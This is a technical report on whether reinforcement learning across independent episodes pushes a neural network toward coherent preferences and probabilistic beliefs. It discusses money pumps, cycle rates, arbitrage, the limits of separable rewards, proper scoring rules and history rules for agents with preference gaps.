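# Whether Training One Network on Separate Episodes Makes Its Choices Consistent Across Episodes

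## Episodes, shared weights and consistent choice

Reinforcement learning trains an AI system, now usually a large neural network, by trial and reward. The system attempts a task, a scoring procedure gives the attempt a number, and the training algorithm adjusts the network to make high-scoring behavior more likely. Developers use this method to turn a language model, a network first trained to predict text, into an assistant that answers questions, writes code or works through long tasks on a computer. Each score covers one attempt, and it is an open question whether this kind of training still makes the system's choices consistent across attempts.

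A network's *weights* are the numbers that determine what it computes. Its *policy* is the probability it gives each possible action for each input, where an action might be a move in a game or the next word of an answer. An *episode* is one self-contained run of a task, and its score is the *reward*. From a batch of episodes and their rewards, the training algorithm estimates a *gradient*, which gives the direction in which a small change to each weight would raise the expected reward. A *gradient update* shifts all the weights slightly in that direction. The network carries no memory of one episode into the next, but the same weights produce its behavior in every episode, which is called *parameter sharing*. An update computed from one episode therefore changes the network that acts in all later ones.

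Where an episode begins and ends is partly a matter of convention. In *Scheming AIs* (2023), Joe Carlsmith separates the "intuitive" episode, a natural-looking unit such as a game of chess or a chat with a user, from the "incentivized" episode, the stretch of time over which training directly pushes the model to care about consequences. The two can differ. Suppose an agent can each day either take 1 point for itself or give 10 points to the next day's agent, and its designers call each day an episode. Simple learning algorithms teach the agent to take the point. But Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, found that some setups, such as an outer loop that copies the best performers among many learners, can teach agents in this type of dilemma to invest in their own future rounds. This report assumes the simpler case, in which nothing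 that happens in one episode affects the inputs or rewards of another, though real training can violate this assumption.

### Coherent preferences and the money pump

An agent has *coherent preferences* if one fixed ranking of the options, or one utility function (which assigns higher numbers to better outcomes), could have produced all its choices. A ranking requires *transitivity*, meaning that an agent that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C, and *completeness*, meaning that for any two options the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them.

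Completeness excludes gaps in an agent's preferences, which an agent can have even though it will choose something when it has to. Suppose that a woman cannot rank a job in Paris against a job in Tokyo, and that another hundred euros on the Paris salary still leaves her undecided. If she had been indifferent between the jobs, the extra money would have made her prefer Paris. She has a preference gap instead, and an agent with such gaps has no single ranking of its options.

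When both conditions hold over a finite list, giving higher-ranked options higher numbers produces a utility function. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) uses this fact to test whether models rank seven moral principles, and its test allows for some error. Under its stricter standard, a model follows a ranking if, for every pair, it chooses the higher-ranked principle with probability at least 0.9.

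The classic illustration of incoherence is the *money pump*, a series of trades that are each acceptable to the agent but together leave it worse off for certain. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson, 2022) opens with a job candidate in 1955 and three contracts: A, a full professorship at $5,000; B, an associate professorship at $5,500; and C, an assistant professorship at $6,000. The candidate prefers A to B and B to C, because in each case the prestige outweighs a small difference in pay. But he prefers C to A, because the difference in pay is large. He starts with A and accepts the dean's offer to swap it for C for a $20 bribe. He then pays the dean another $20 to swap C for B, and another $20 to swap B for A. He ends up with the contract he started with and $60 less.

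Gustafsson does not find this version convincing, since a candidate who knew all three offers in advance could foresee the loop and decline. The pump works against an agent that judges each offer as if it would never face another choice, which he calls myopic choice. It can also work against an agent that compares whole plans and sets out on an acceptable one without asking whether it will later abandon that plan. He builds other pumps for agents with foresight. A network that meets the three offers in three separate episodes is in the myopic position whether or not it can plan, because it cannot know what it chose in the other two. But if the episodes are independent, the pump cannot run, because the contract from the first trade is not available in the second and no episode contains the loop. The network still chooses A over B in one episode, B over C in another and C over A in a third,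 but only an observer who compares the episodes can find this pattern, which is called *cross-episode incoherence*.

### Two measures of inconsistency

The *cycle rate* is the share of option triples on which the pairwise choices form a circle, such as A over B, B over C and C over A. Three options make three pairs, and each pair can go two ways, so there are eight possible patterns. Six of them match the six ways to rank three options, and the other two are circles, one in each direction. An agent with no preferences, choosing by coin flip, would therefore have a cycle rate of 2 in 8, or 25%, rather than 100%.

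A cycle rate above zero does not by itself show that the agent lacks a ranking. Suppose an agent ranks A above B and B above C, and decides each pair correctly with probability p, independently of the other pairs. Its choices form a cycle if it errs only on A against C, with probability p²(1 − p), or if it errs on both other pairs but not on A against C, with probability p(1 − p)². The cycle rate is the sum of these, p(1 − p), which is 9% when p is 0.9. Asking each question many times and taking the majority answer removes most of this noise.

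Researchers can also test for noise directly. If choices come from one hidden score per option plus the same kind of random error in every comparison, the choice frequencies must obey a stricter rule. For example, if A beats B in 70% of trials and B beats C in 80%, A must beat C in at least 80%. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) reports violations of this rule that such error cannot explain, in every combination of model and dataset tested. Cycles therefore can't simply be dismissed as noise, though a raw cycle rate still includes both noise and real conflict.

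The order in which a question lists its options can also affect the cycle rate. A model that always picks the first option will produce a cycle 25% of the time if the order is random, and every time if the questions are "A or B", "B or C" and "C or A". *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026), which measures coherence by the probability of a cycle, found that models with a strong bias of this sort were more likely to show intransitive preferences. Its main results include those models, on the view that intransitive choices count whatever their cause. The cause matters when measuring the effects of training, however, because a fall in the cycle rate may only mean that the model has stopped favoring the first option.

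The second measure, *arbitrage profit*, applies to beliefs. It is the sure gain per unit staked that an opponent could make by betting against a model's stated probabilities. A probability of 0.6 for an event implies a fair price of 60 cents for a ticket that pays one dollar if the event occurs. If a model gives 0.6 for rain tomorrow in one session and 0.6 for no rain in another, an opponent can sell it half a ticket on each for 30 cents apiece. Exactly one of the half-tickets will pay out, so the opponent collects 60 cents, owes 50 and keeps 10. The two halves add up to one unit of stake, so the arbitrage profit is 0.1. In general, if a model gives probability p to an event and q to its negation, the profit is half the distance between p + q and 1. When the sum is less than 1, the opponent buys the tickets instead of selling them.

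Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, extends the calculation to any collection of events. The opponent chooses stakes, with sizes adding up to at most one, to maximize its worst-case profit. By a theorem of Bruno de Finetti, this maximum is zero exactly when a single probability measure fits all the stated numbers. Andrews adds the practical condition that the model stay in one role, such as weather forecaster, for the whole batch of questions, since it is unclear why answers given in different roles should agree. He also warns that coherence does not guarantee good behavior, because a model can pass every test and still have a terrible utility function.

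### The dispute over coherence arguments

The expectation that capable AI systems will be coherent owes much to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, and his 2017 essay *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*. The essay starts with a money pump involving pizza toppings, then gives an example with quantities. Alice has 8 apples and 1 orange. She trades the 8 apples for 2 oranges, then one orange for 2 apples, then another orange for 3 apples, and ends with 5 apples and 1 orange. She priced an orange at four apples, then two, then three, and lost three apples for nothing. No single trade was foolish, since some people value an orange at four apples and others at two, but she lost apples because her prices were inconsistent.

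Yudkowsky applies the same reasoning to a hospital budget, where an administrator who saves as many lives as the money allows must act as if each life had one consistent price. He also applies it to someone who gives a coin a 60% chance of heads and a 70% chance of tails. By the measure above, those beliefs let an opponent gain 0.15 per unit. Yudkowsky claims more generally that an agent that never defeats its own ends in such ways will look, from outside, as if it were maximizing expected utility, which is the average of the utilities of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. If powerful AI systems waste little, they should look like that too.

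The best-known theorem about rational choice does not show that training will make an agent's choices consistent. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences over gambles match those of an expected-utility maximizer exactly when they satisfy four axioms: completeness, transitivity, independence (mixing the same chance of a third outcome into both options does not reverse a preference) and continuity (no outcome is so bad that the agent would refuse even the tiniest risk of it for a gain). The theorem does not cover losses or exploitation. Money-pump arguments try to show that an agent who violates the axioms can be led into a sure loss, but they need further premises. Gustafsson defends these arguments, but he calls his argument for continuity only almost a money pump, and his argument for transitivity assumes completeness. Critics dispute completeness itself,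 because an agent with gaps in its preferences can avoid exploitation by remembering which options it has already turned down. Gustafsson's conclusions are also about what rationality requires of an agent, and it takes a further argument to show that a training process will produce an agent that meets those requirements.

The risk of exploitation gives capable systems a reason to be consistent, but the strength of that reason depends on whether anyone is there to exploit them. A system with cyclic preferences loses nothing through them if nobody trades against it, and a swindler usually has easier methods than a money pump, such as lying. Consistency also takes computation and effort. Company boards decide by majority vote, which, as Gustafsson notes, can produce circular preferences even when every voter is consistent, yet companies survive in competitive markets. It is more defensible to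 claim that a system under strong pressure to perform will come closer to maximizing expected utility than it otherwise would, mostly in situations where inconsistency hurts its performance.

Grace (2021) reaches a similar position in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, which names three ways incoherence could be reformed: the agent may have reason to fix its own preferences, the process that produces the agent may favor coherent ones, and coherent agents may outcompete the rest. Training is an example of the second. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), written mainly by Grace, calls the resulting influence *coherence pressure* and lists the conditions for an agent to reform without outside help. The agent must be able to detect the conflict, the realistic loss must be large enough to matter, the prospect of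 loss must move the agent towards coherence, and the agent must be able to alter its preferences. Similar conditions apply to reform by an outsider with power over the agent. The page adds that, for all anyone knows, the pressure may act "so weakly as to be often irrelevant". Grace points out that humans remain incoherent after hundreds of thousands of years.

Grace also answers an objection that applies to every measurement of cycles. Any behavior maximizes some utility function if the function can assign a value to each exact history. For example, an agent that trades fifteen blue balls for a red ball on Tuesdays and ten on other days is consistent if it regards Tuesday's red balls as a different good. Grace replies that coherence concerns behavior together with the preferences that actually produce it, and that these can conflict even when an outsider could invent preferences that would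 justify the behavior. With a trained network, the difficulty is practical because, before counting three answers as a cycle, a tester has to decide that option A in the first session is the same option as A in the third, despite different wording or a different surrounding task.

### Direct and indirect penalties

Under the working assumption, training could discourage a circle that spans three episodes in two ways. A *direct penalty* is reward that the network loses in some episode because of the inconsistent choice itself. An *indirect penalty* is a reduction in inconsistency that results from updates made for other reasons, with no term of the reward depending on it. Carlsmith makes a similar distinction for goals. A model that earns reward for gold coins within ten minutes may learn to want gold coins for all time, and it may learn this longer-term goal because it is simpler to learn.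 Training then favors that goal by "some other, less direct route", since nothing that happens after the ten minutes influences a gradient.

Suppose a developer trains a network on three kinds of episode, offering A or B, B or C, and C or A, and rewards only the politeness of the answer. All eight patterns of choice receive the same reward, so two networks that differ only in whether their choices form a cycle have equal expected reward. Training could still change the cycle rate, because the politeness updates shift the same weights that determine the choices. A cycle rate of 25% might fall to 5%, which would be an indirect penalty in the full sense, or it might stay at 25%. A rate that started low might also rise, if the updates disrupt choices that were previously consistent.

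## What rewards added up over episodes can detect

The politeness example depends on the form of the training objective. Let x be the input that opens an episode, such as a question or an offer, and let d(x) be the share of training episodes that open with it. Let π(y | x) be the probability that the network responds with y, and R(x, y) the reward for that response. Training tries to raise the expected reward:

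J = Σₓ d(x) Σᵧ π(y | x) R(x, y)

The inner sum averages the reward over the possible responses to one input, and the outer sum averages over inputs. An objective like this is called *separable* because each term depends on the network's behavior on only one input. Changing the response to one input doesn't affect the terms for other inputs, and no term depends on whether two responses agree.

The usual algorithms for language models keep this form, even those that compare answers. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), for example, samples several answers to the same prompt and favors those that beat the group's average. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (Davis and Recht, 2025) shows that, when answers are graded as right or wrong, several such algorithms all increase the average of h(p) over prompts, where p is the probability of answering a prompt correctly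 and h is an increasing function. For REINFORCE, the basic algorithm, h(p) = p. For rejection sampling, which trains only on the right answers, h(p) is close to log p, and for GRPO it is close to the arcsine of √p. The choice of h changes how much each prompt's success counts, but each term in the average still involves only one prompt.

### Rewards cannot score agreement itself

Suppose a developer wants a network to give the same answer to a yes-or-no question in two episodes and does not care which answer it gives. Yes-yes and no-no should tie for the highest total reward, and the mixed patterns, yes-no and no-yes, should get less. No sum of per-episode rewards can produce this ranking. The two matching patterns together contain one yes and one no in each episode, and so do the two mixed patterns, so both pairs have the same combined total. If yes-yes and no-no both get the maximum, yes-no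 and no-yes must get it too.

Research on which goals a reward function can express has reached the same result in a more general setting. A *Markov* reward depends only on the current state and action, not on what the agent does elsewhere. A one-choice episode is the simplest case, with the input as the state. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) gives the example of an agent that should "always go in the same direction". No Markov reward expresses this task, because any policy that mixes the actions of two optimal policies must also be optimal. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) describes an environment with two states and two actions, where a designer accepts only three of the four possible policies. Any reward that makes those three optimal also makes the fourth optimal. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) calls this the entailment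 type of counterexample, in which the desirability of an action depends on behavior elsewhere in the environment, as it does when the goal is agreement between episodes.

The argument also shows that rewards added up over episodes cannot make both circles of preference (A over B, B over C, C over A, and the reverse) earn less than every ranking. Any pattern of choices on the pairs A/B, B/C and C/A, together with the pattern that reverses every choice, includes each possible choice once, so the two always earn the same combined total. The opposite of a ranking is the reverse ranking, and the opposite of one circle is the other circle. If both circles earned less than every ranking, their combined total would be lower than that of a ranking and its reverse, which is impossible because the totals are equal. A developer who wants to penalize circles as such has to add a term computed from several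 answers at once. Andrews proposes such terms, including the sure loss on a batch of stated probabilities, and notes that they need no labels because the logical relations between the questions are known in advance.

Abel and colleagues also find that a reward can meet a weaker requirement, in which the three acceptable policies may earn different amounts. Giving the second action a lower reward in both states then makes the unwanted policy earn less than any of them. A separable reward can therefore penalize a particular inconsistent pattern, but only by favoring some options over others.

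### The paid cycle

Rewards usually favor some options, so separability alone does not make incoherence undetectable. Suppose training contains three kinds of episode, each with one offer to swap an item for another at a fee e. All three use the same reward function, which is the value V of the item the network holds at the end minus any fee it has paid. The network accepts every offer.

| The network holds | Offer | Change in reward if it accepts |
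|---|---|---|
| A | C, for fee e | V(C) − V(A) − e |
| C | B, for fee e | V(B) − V(C) − e |
| B | A, for fee e | V(A) − V(B) − e |

Each value appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the values cancel and the three changes add up to −3e. Their average is −e, so at least one swap lowers its own episode's reward by e or more. If A is worth 11, B 10 and C 12, and the fee e is 0.2, the changes are +0.8, −2.2 and +0.8, which add up to −0.6. A network that refused only the swap that gives up C for B would gain 1.6.

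Gustafsson's job candidate suffered the same loss in a single run of trades. Here the trades happen in separate episodes, but the reward function measures all three swaps on one scale, so the loss still appears in the total. The loss is a direct penalty, because the network would have earned more in the same episode by refusing the swap. The argument works for a cycle of any length, because with n options the changes in reward add up to −ne, so at least one swap must lose e or more.

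However, the penalty is for choosing an inferior item, not for the clash between choices. A network with the consistent ranking B over C over A would also swap C for B and lose the same 2.2. This is clearer with free choices. If choosing A earns 3, B earns 2 and C earns 1, the correct ranking earns 8 over the three pairs, because the network takes A twice and B once. Either circle takes each option once and earns 6. The reverse ranking takes C twice and B once and earns 4. The totals for all six rankings are 8, 7, 7, 5, 5 and 4, so a circle earns the average and more than three of the six rankings. Training on this reward removes circles by pushing the network toward the correct ranking, which happens to be consistent.

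Training pushes less strongly against a bad swap when that swap is rarely offered. In the example with the fee, suppose the offer of B for C makes up 1% of episodes and the other two offers share the rest equally. The network that accepts everything then gains 0.77 per episode on average, so its total is positive even though it trades in a circle. Refusing the bad swap would raise the average to 0.792. Training can still find this improvement of 0.022, but noise in the sampled rewards can easily hide it.

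The push also depends on how consistently the network already behaves. Suppose a grader marks refusal as right and the network refuses 1% of the time. The functions that Davis and Recht derive give an expected push on the log-odds of refusing of about 0.01 under REINFORCE, 0.1 under GRPO with many samples per prompt, and 1 under a logarithmic objective. If the network refuses in none of the sampled answers, training has no refusals to reinforce. Davis and Recht make this point about reinforcement learning generally, writing that no algorithm of this family makes progress if neither the base model nor the engineer can produce correct answers.

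### When a cycle costs no reward

The derivation guarantees a scored mistake only if the same values and a scored fee apply in all three episodes, and training includes all three. Otherwise, the cycle may not reduce the total reward.

When the network chooses freely and all three options earn the same reward, every pattern of choices earns the same total, as in the politeness example. If the reward includes the swap fee, each swap between these tied options loses e. If the reward omits the fee but the options differ in value, the changes in reward over a cycle of three swaps add up to zero without all being zero, so at least one must be negative. With a single set of values, therefore, a cycle of swaps avoids any direct penalty only if the options tie and the reward omits the fee. Suppose an assistant manages a company's software subscriptions, and a grader checks only whether the chosen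 plan meets the company's requirements. If three plans all meet them, the assistant can switch from one to the next and back to the first, at $20 a switch, without losing any reward, although the company loses $60.

In *Absolutist AI*, Barrington (2023) proposes training AI systems with absolute prohibitions, for instance by punishing a medical system for prescribing a painkiller that has a 50% chance of killing the patient, even when the drug works. Such agents violate the axioms of expected utility. According to coherence arguments, they can therefore be led into losing value, and training will push them out of their prohibitions. Barrington replies that these agents still maximize reward in such situations, because the reward counts the risk taken as well as the value of the outcome, so a loss of value need not be a loss of reward.

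One of Barrington's cases shows how a reward added up over episodes could train a network to make choices that conflict across episodes. Ronnie aims a revolver at Amber, with one of its hundred chambers loaded. If the loaded chamber is in position, pulling the trigger kills her, but not pulling it leaves many other people to die. If an empty chamber is in position, pulling only frightens her. Ronnie may not kill for any benefit, but he may take a 1% risk of killing when enough is at stake, so he should pull. Yet if he knew whether the chamber was loaded, he should not pull in either case. His choices violate the *sure-thing principle*, by which an act that is right whichever way a fact turns out is also right when the fact is unknown. If a developer puts the three states of knowledge into three episodes and rewards the choice that Barrington's theory recommends in each, every episode receives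 full reward, and the violation can be found only by comparing the episodes.

Disagreement among graders can even reward a cycle. Suppose that three raters rank the options A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, and that a randomly chosen rater gives the network a reward of 1 for each choice the rater agrees with. Two of the three raters prefer A to B, two prefer B to C and two prefer C to A. A network that chooses A over B, B over C and C over A therefore earns an average of 2/3 in each episode, or 2 in total. Following the ranking A-B-C earns an average total of 5/3, and no ranking does better, so training on this reward teaches the network to choose in a cycle.

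Disagreement does not have this effect if the raters give each option a number and every rater is equally likely to grade any episode. The expected rewards are then averages of the raters' numbers, which form a single set of values, so the guarantee of a scored mistake holds again. The guarantee fails if the choice of rater depends on the pair. With Gustafsson's contracts, this could happen if a rater who cares about prestige always graded A against B and B against C, while a rater who cares about pay always graded C against A.

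Finally, rewards can't detect a cycle if training never offers one of its pairs. A hundred options make 4,950 pairs, and a training set might contain only the 99 that link each option to the next in a list. Those 99 pairs contain no closed loop, so any combination of choices on them fits some ranking, and the reward contains no information about the other 4,851. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* describes the equivalent problem within a single environment, where no Markov reward gives different values to two policies that differ only in what they do in a state neither ever reaches. The network's choices on the missing pairs depend on how updates from other episodes change the shared weights.

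### Incoherent forecasts under proper scoring

For beliefs, a mathematical theorem takes the place of the paid cycle. A *scoring rule* assigns a penalty to a stated probability once the truth is known. The *Brier score*, for example, is the squared distance between the stated probability and the truth value (1 for true, 0 for false). A rule is *proper* if a forecaster minimizes her expected penalty only by stating the probability she believes. Someone who believes that an event has a 0.6 chance expects a Brier penalty of 0.24 if she reports 0.6, and 0.2425 if she reports 0.65. The unsquared distance is not proper, because she expects a penalty of 0.48 if she reports 0.6 but 0.47 if she reports 0.65.

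In *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007) add up the penalties over a list of events and prove that every incoherent set of forecasts has a coherent alternative with a lower total penalty, whatever happens. Coherent sets have no such alternative. De Finetti had already established this for squared distance, and in *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination Results for Proper Scoring Rules*, Pruss (2021) later showed that the result still holds when the scoring rule has certain jumps.

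The model that gives 0.6 for rain tomorrow and 0.6 for no rain illustrates the theorem. If it rains, the penalties are 0.16 and 0.36, for a total of 0.52. If it stays dry, the penalties swap and the total is the same. A model that gives 0.5 to both questions gets two penalties of 0.25, for a total of 0.50, in either case. The two questions can be in separate episodes, because the theorem is about a plain sum of individual scores, with no term that compares the answers.

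The proof treats the two forecasts as a point in a square, with the probability of rain on one axis and the probability of no rain on the other. The truth will be one of two corners, (1, 0) or (0, 1), and the coherent forecasts are the points on the line between them. The point (0.6, 0.6) lies off this line, and the nearest point on it, (0.5, 0.5), is closer to both corners. With more events, the coherent forecasts fill the region spanned by all the possible truths, and the point in this region nearest to an incoherent forecast always scores better than that forecast. For other proper scoring rules, the proof replaces squared distance with a different measure of separation.

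For an event and its negation, the avoidable part of the Brier penalty is twice the square of the arbitrage profit. A profit of 0.1 per unit staked, as in the rain example, corresponds to an avoidable penalty of 0.02, while a profit of 0.01 corresponds to only 0.0002. Proper scoring therefore provides a weaker incentive to remove an inconsistency as it shrinks, even though an opponent's profit falls only in proportion to the inconsistency.

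As with rankings, coherence does not guarantee a good score. A model that gives 0.1 for rain and 0.9 for no rain is coherent, but if it rains, its penalty is 1.62, compared with 0.52 for the incoherent model. The theorem shows only that for each incoherent forecast, there is a coherent one that beats it. It does not show whether training will find that forecast.

Predd and colleagues also find that the result holds when each event has a different proper rule, so graders can use different penalties as long as they agree on what happened. But a coherent rival may do no better than the incoherent forecast if an event's score is always zero. This is true of any event that training never asks about, since its forecast adds nothing to the sum.

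The theorem also doesn't cover the common reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. As *SanSi* (2026) explains, the expected reward is the probability the model puts on the correct option, and it is largest when the model puts all its probability on one option. This is the unsquared distance in another form. Under it, the forecasts 0.6 and 0.6 get a total penalty of 1.0 whether or not it rains, the same as 0.5 and 0.5, so neither pair beats the other in every case. If rain is more likely than not, this reward still pushes the model toward always answering "yes" to rain and "no" to no rain, which is consistent but overconfident. If the model also writes a percentage next to its answer, the reward doesn't depend on it. *SanSi* fixes the reward by subtracting the probability the model assigned to its answer, which makes the expected update follow the Brier score up to a constant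 factor. In each of three training runs, this reward produced a lower calibration error than ordinary supervised training, so the model's confidence matched its accuracy more closely.

Reason, Shirvaikar and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models*, call a model coherent if its current prediction equals the average of the predictions it expects to make after seeing new data. They point out that a model can predict accurately at every input and still fail this test, because the test concerns how the model updates. Scores on current forecasts alone therefore cannot show that a model is coherent.

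### When style reveals the author

Language models first learn by predicting text. The usual training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the word that came next, which is a proper scoring rule. Yet Dragonevskiy (2026) proves in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, a single-author preprint from September without external peer review, that the best possible predictor under this loss can give conflicting probabilities for one claim.

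His theorem concerns a body of text by two authors who write equally often. The first always asserts a claim and prefers style one, while the second always denies it and prefers style two. Each sometimes uses the other's style, so style and author have some correlation ρ. If ρ is 0.4, each author uses their preferred style 70% of the time. The best predictor therefore gives a probability of 0.7 that text in style one asserts the claim, and 0.3 for text in style two. An opponent who treats these probabilities as prices can buy a ticket on the claim for 30 cents in style two and sell one for 70 cents in style one. The payouts cancel whether or not the claim is true, so the opponent keeps 40 cents. The bet involves two tickets, so the arbitrage profit per unit staked is 0.2.

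More data or a larger network would not help, because the predictor in the theorem is already perfect. Dragonevskiy concedes that the arithmetic is elementary. Anyone can check it with Bayes' rule, so the lack of peer review matters little for the theorem.

This is consistent with the theorem of Predd and colleagues, even though the logarithmic loss is proper and the optimum is incoherent, because the two results differ in what settles the forecasts. In the theorem, one state of the world settles every forecast, so a claim that is true in one episode is true in all of them. In Dragonevskiy's corpus, each document's author settles the forecast by writing the claim or its denial. "This document asserts the claim" is a different event for each document, so 0.7 and 0.3 are coherent probabilities for two different events. They conflict only when someone reads them as two probabilities for the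 claim itself.

The Brier score measures the effect of this choice. The table gives the average penalty per answer for a model that follows style and one that ignores it, when both styles are equally common.

| What settles the score | 0.7 in style one, 0.3 in style two | 0.5 in both styles |
|---|---|---|
| What the document's author wrote | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| Whether the claim is true | 0.29 | 0.25 |

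Training favors the model whose answers vary with style under the first scoring method, but the consistent model does better under the second, whether the claim is true or false. The two authors act like graders who disagree, and which one is more likely to grade an answer depends on its style. If style and author were unrelated, ρ would be zero and the best prediction would be 0.5 in both styles.

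Dragonevskiy concludes that only an added term that compares contexts can close the gap. This is correct if the rest of the objective stays the same, but too strong in general. A developer could also ask about the same claim in both styles and score each answer against the known truth. A model that maximizes the sum of those scores would be consistent, even without a term that compares contexts. This may be harder in practice, since such scoring did not by itself shrink the gap between question formats in Dragonevskiy's training experiments. Reinforcement learning on questions with verified answers also scores answers against the truth, but reinforcement learning from human ratings may resemble the original objective if people who write in different styles also reward different answers.

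Style is evidence about who is writing, and a reasoner should use all the evidence it has, so one could object that the predictor has done nothing wrong. Dragonevskiy accepts this as a description of the corpus, but he argues that it changes once people ask the model questions. A user's choice of language or format is not a sample from the process that produced the training text, and it is not evidence about whether the claim is true. He requires equal probabilities only across phrasings that the model's deployer has declared equivalent in meaning. He uses "defect" to mean a mismatch between what training rewards, which is simulating authors, and what an assistant is for.

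The reply is convincing when the deployer's declaration is sound. A patient and a pharmacist may ask about the same drug in different words and need different explanations, but the probability that the drug is safe at a given dose for a given person should not depend on who asked. The declaration would be unsound if the phrasing indicated whose opinion the user wanted. For example, a user who writes in the style of a 1950s textbook and wants the passage continued needs the probability that such a textbook would assert the claim. A model does not contradict itself if it gives a different probability there than it gives when asked whether the claim is true.

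## Two ways to repair an inconsistency exploited within an episode

An episode can also contain a whole series of trades, like those the dean offered to Gustafsson's job candidate. A network with conflicting preferences can then lose reward before the episode ends, and training directly penalizes the choices that led to the loss. The network can stop losing reward by changing its ranking of the options, which also changes its choices in other episodes. Or it can keep its ranking and learn a *history rule*, which avoids the loss by using the record of earlier offers in the same episode. The two repairs can earn the same reward, but a history rule does nothing in a new episode, where there is no record to use.

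### The same reward for both repairs

Suppose an agent prefers A+ to A and has a preference gap between B and each of them. In the earlier example of two jobs, A+ is the Paris job with the extra hundred euros, A is the same job without them, and B is the job in Tokyo. The agent starts an episode with A+. A trader offers B in exchange for A+ and, if the agent accepts, offers A in exchange for B. The agent has no preference in either trade, so it accepts each offer with probability 1/2 and ends with A in a quarter of episodes. The grader ranks A+ above A and does not rank B. The reward is −1 if the agent ends with an option ranked below one it has held, and 0 otherwise, so the expected reward is −0.25.

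The agent can repair its ranking by putting B above A+, between A+ and A, or below A. The table compares these rankings with a history rule.

| Agent | B for A+ | A for B, after giving up A+ | Reward | A for B, in a fresh session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | Accepts half the time | Accepts half the time | −0.25 | Accepts half the time |
| Ranks B above A+ | Accepts | Refuses | 0 | Refuses |
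| Ranks B between A+ and A | Refuses | Never gets the offer | 0 | Refuses |
| Ranks B below A | Refuses | Never gets the offer | 0 | Accepts |
| Learns a history rule | Accepts half the time | Refuses | 0 | Accepts half the time |

Suppose that, after training, a user brings A+ to one session, where the agent decides whether to swap it for B. If it does, the user brings B to a new session, where the agent decides whether to swap it for A. An agent with any of the three rankings refuses at least one of these swaps, so the user never ends up with A. An agent with the history rule can't see in the second session that the user started with A+, so it again accepts half the time. The user ends up with A in a quarter of cases, the same as before training.

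A smaller change to the preferences is also enough. If the agent learns to prefer B to A but still has no preference between B and A+, it still swaps A+ for B half the time but never swaps B for A. The agent earns 0 and avoids the loss across sessions, so a repair can carry over to other episodes without giving the agent a complete ranking.

### Where the history rule comes from

The philosopher Elliott Thornley has proposed a history rule for agents with preference gaps, under which an agent that has turned down an option never settles on anything it ranks below that option. He defends the rule in a comment on *Why Not Subagents?*, a 2023 essay by the AI alignment researchers John Wentworth and David Lorell. In the example, the agent may swap A+ for B but must then refuse A.

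If the agent's preferences are transitive, this rule always leaves it an allowed choice and never makes it choose against a preference. Suppose the agent has not turned down or given up anything it prefers to the item it holds. If it prefers a new offer to that item, it can accept. By transitivity, it would also prefer anything ranked above the offer to the item it holds, so it has not turned down or given up any such thing. If it does not prefer the offer, it can keep what it has. In both cases, it still has not turned down or given up anything it prefers to the item it ends up with.

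This argument fails when preferences are circular. Gustafsson's candidate prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Once he has swapped A for C and the dean offers B, he must end up with either B, which he ranks below A, or C, which he ranks below B. A weaker rule, never to accept anything ranked below an option he has held, still stops the money pump. Under it he refuses B, even though he prefers it to C, and loses only the first $20. In a new session that starts with C, he would accept B, so his cycle across episodes remains.

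Decision theorists call this kind of behavior *resolute choice*, a principle Edward McClennen introduced in 1990. A resolute agent picks its favorite plan at the start and carries it out, even when a later step goes against its preferences at that point. Gustafsson argues that resolute choice is not a satisfactory escape from money pumps. But training can produce a resolute network whether or not resoluteness is rational, because the reward depends only on what the network does.

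*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen, 2023) shows that an agent with gaps in its preferences can avoid exploitation without ever choosing against those preferences. Under Petersen's rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, the agent may pick any still-acceptable plan that no other still-acceptable plan beat at an earlier point. He proves that an agent following this rule with foresight never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, even under uncertainty. The proof assumes that the agent's preferences contain no cycle that includes a strict preference.

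Petersen also argues that such a rule does not fill in the agent's preferences at all if the agent knows in advance which offers are coming. If new options turn up unexpectedly, the rule can force a choice between options the agent does not rank. For example, the agent that gave up A+ without expecting an offer of A must keep B, but the choice between A+ and B stays open. In general, if the agent ranks options within groups but not between them, at least one option per group remains open to arbitrary choice, however many trades the agent faces.

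### The case that gaps disappear

Wentworth and Lorell argue that agents with preference gaps tend to lose them. Their example is an agent made up of two people, John and David, who share a pizza and can each veto any swap. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. David ranks anchovy above both and John ranks it below both, so the pair has a preference gap between anchovy and each of the other toppings. Pepperoni, mushroom and anchovy correspond to A+, A and B. When the pair has a mushroom pizza, John vetoes a swap for anchovy, and when it has anchovy, David vetoes a swap for pepperoni.

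Both would do better under a contract in which John gives up the first veto and David the second. If one swap comes up more often than the other, they can let chance decide whether each promise applies, so that they eat anchovy as often as before. The contract gives them more pepperoni and less mushroom. Suppose half of all evenings start with mushroom and an offer of anchovy, and the other half start with anchovy and an offer of pepperoni. With the vetoes, they eat mushroom on half the evenings and anchovy on the rest. Under the contract, they eat anchovy on half and pepperoni on the rest.

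Even if each of these evenings, with its single swap, were a separate episode, an ordinary reward would still favor the contract. If the reward gives each pizza a number, with pepperoni above mushroom, then by the same reasoning as for the paid cycle, at least one of the two swaps raises the reward in its own episode, and a network that refuses both gives up reward. But such a reward already ranks anchovy against the other two pizzas. The reward in the A+ example gives B no number, so it has no such effect.

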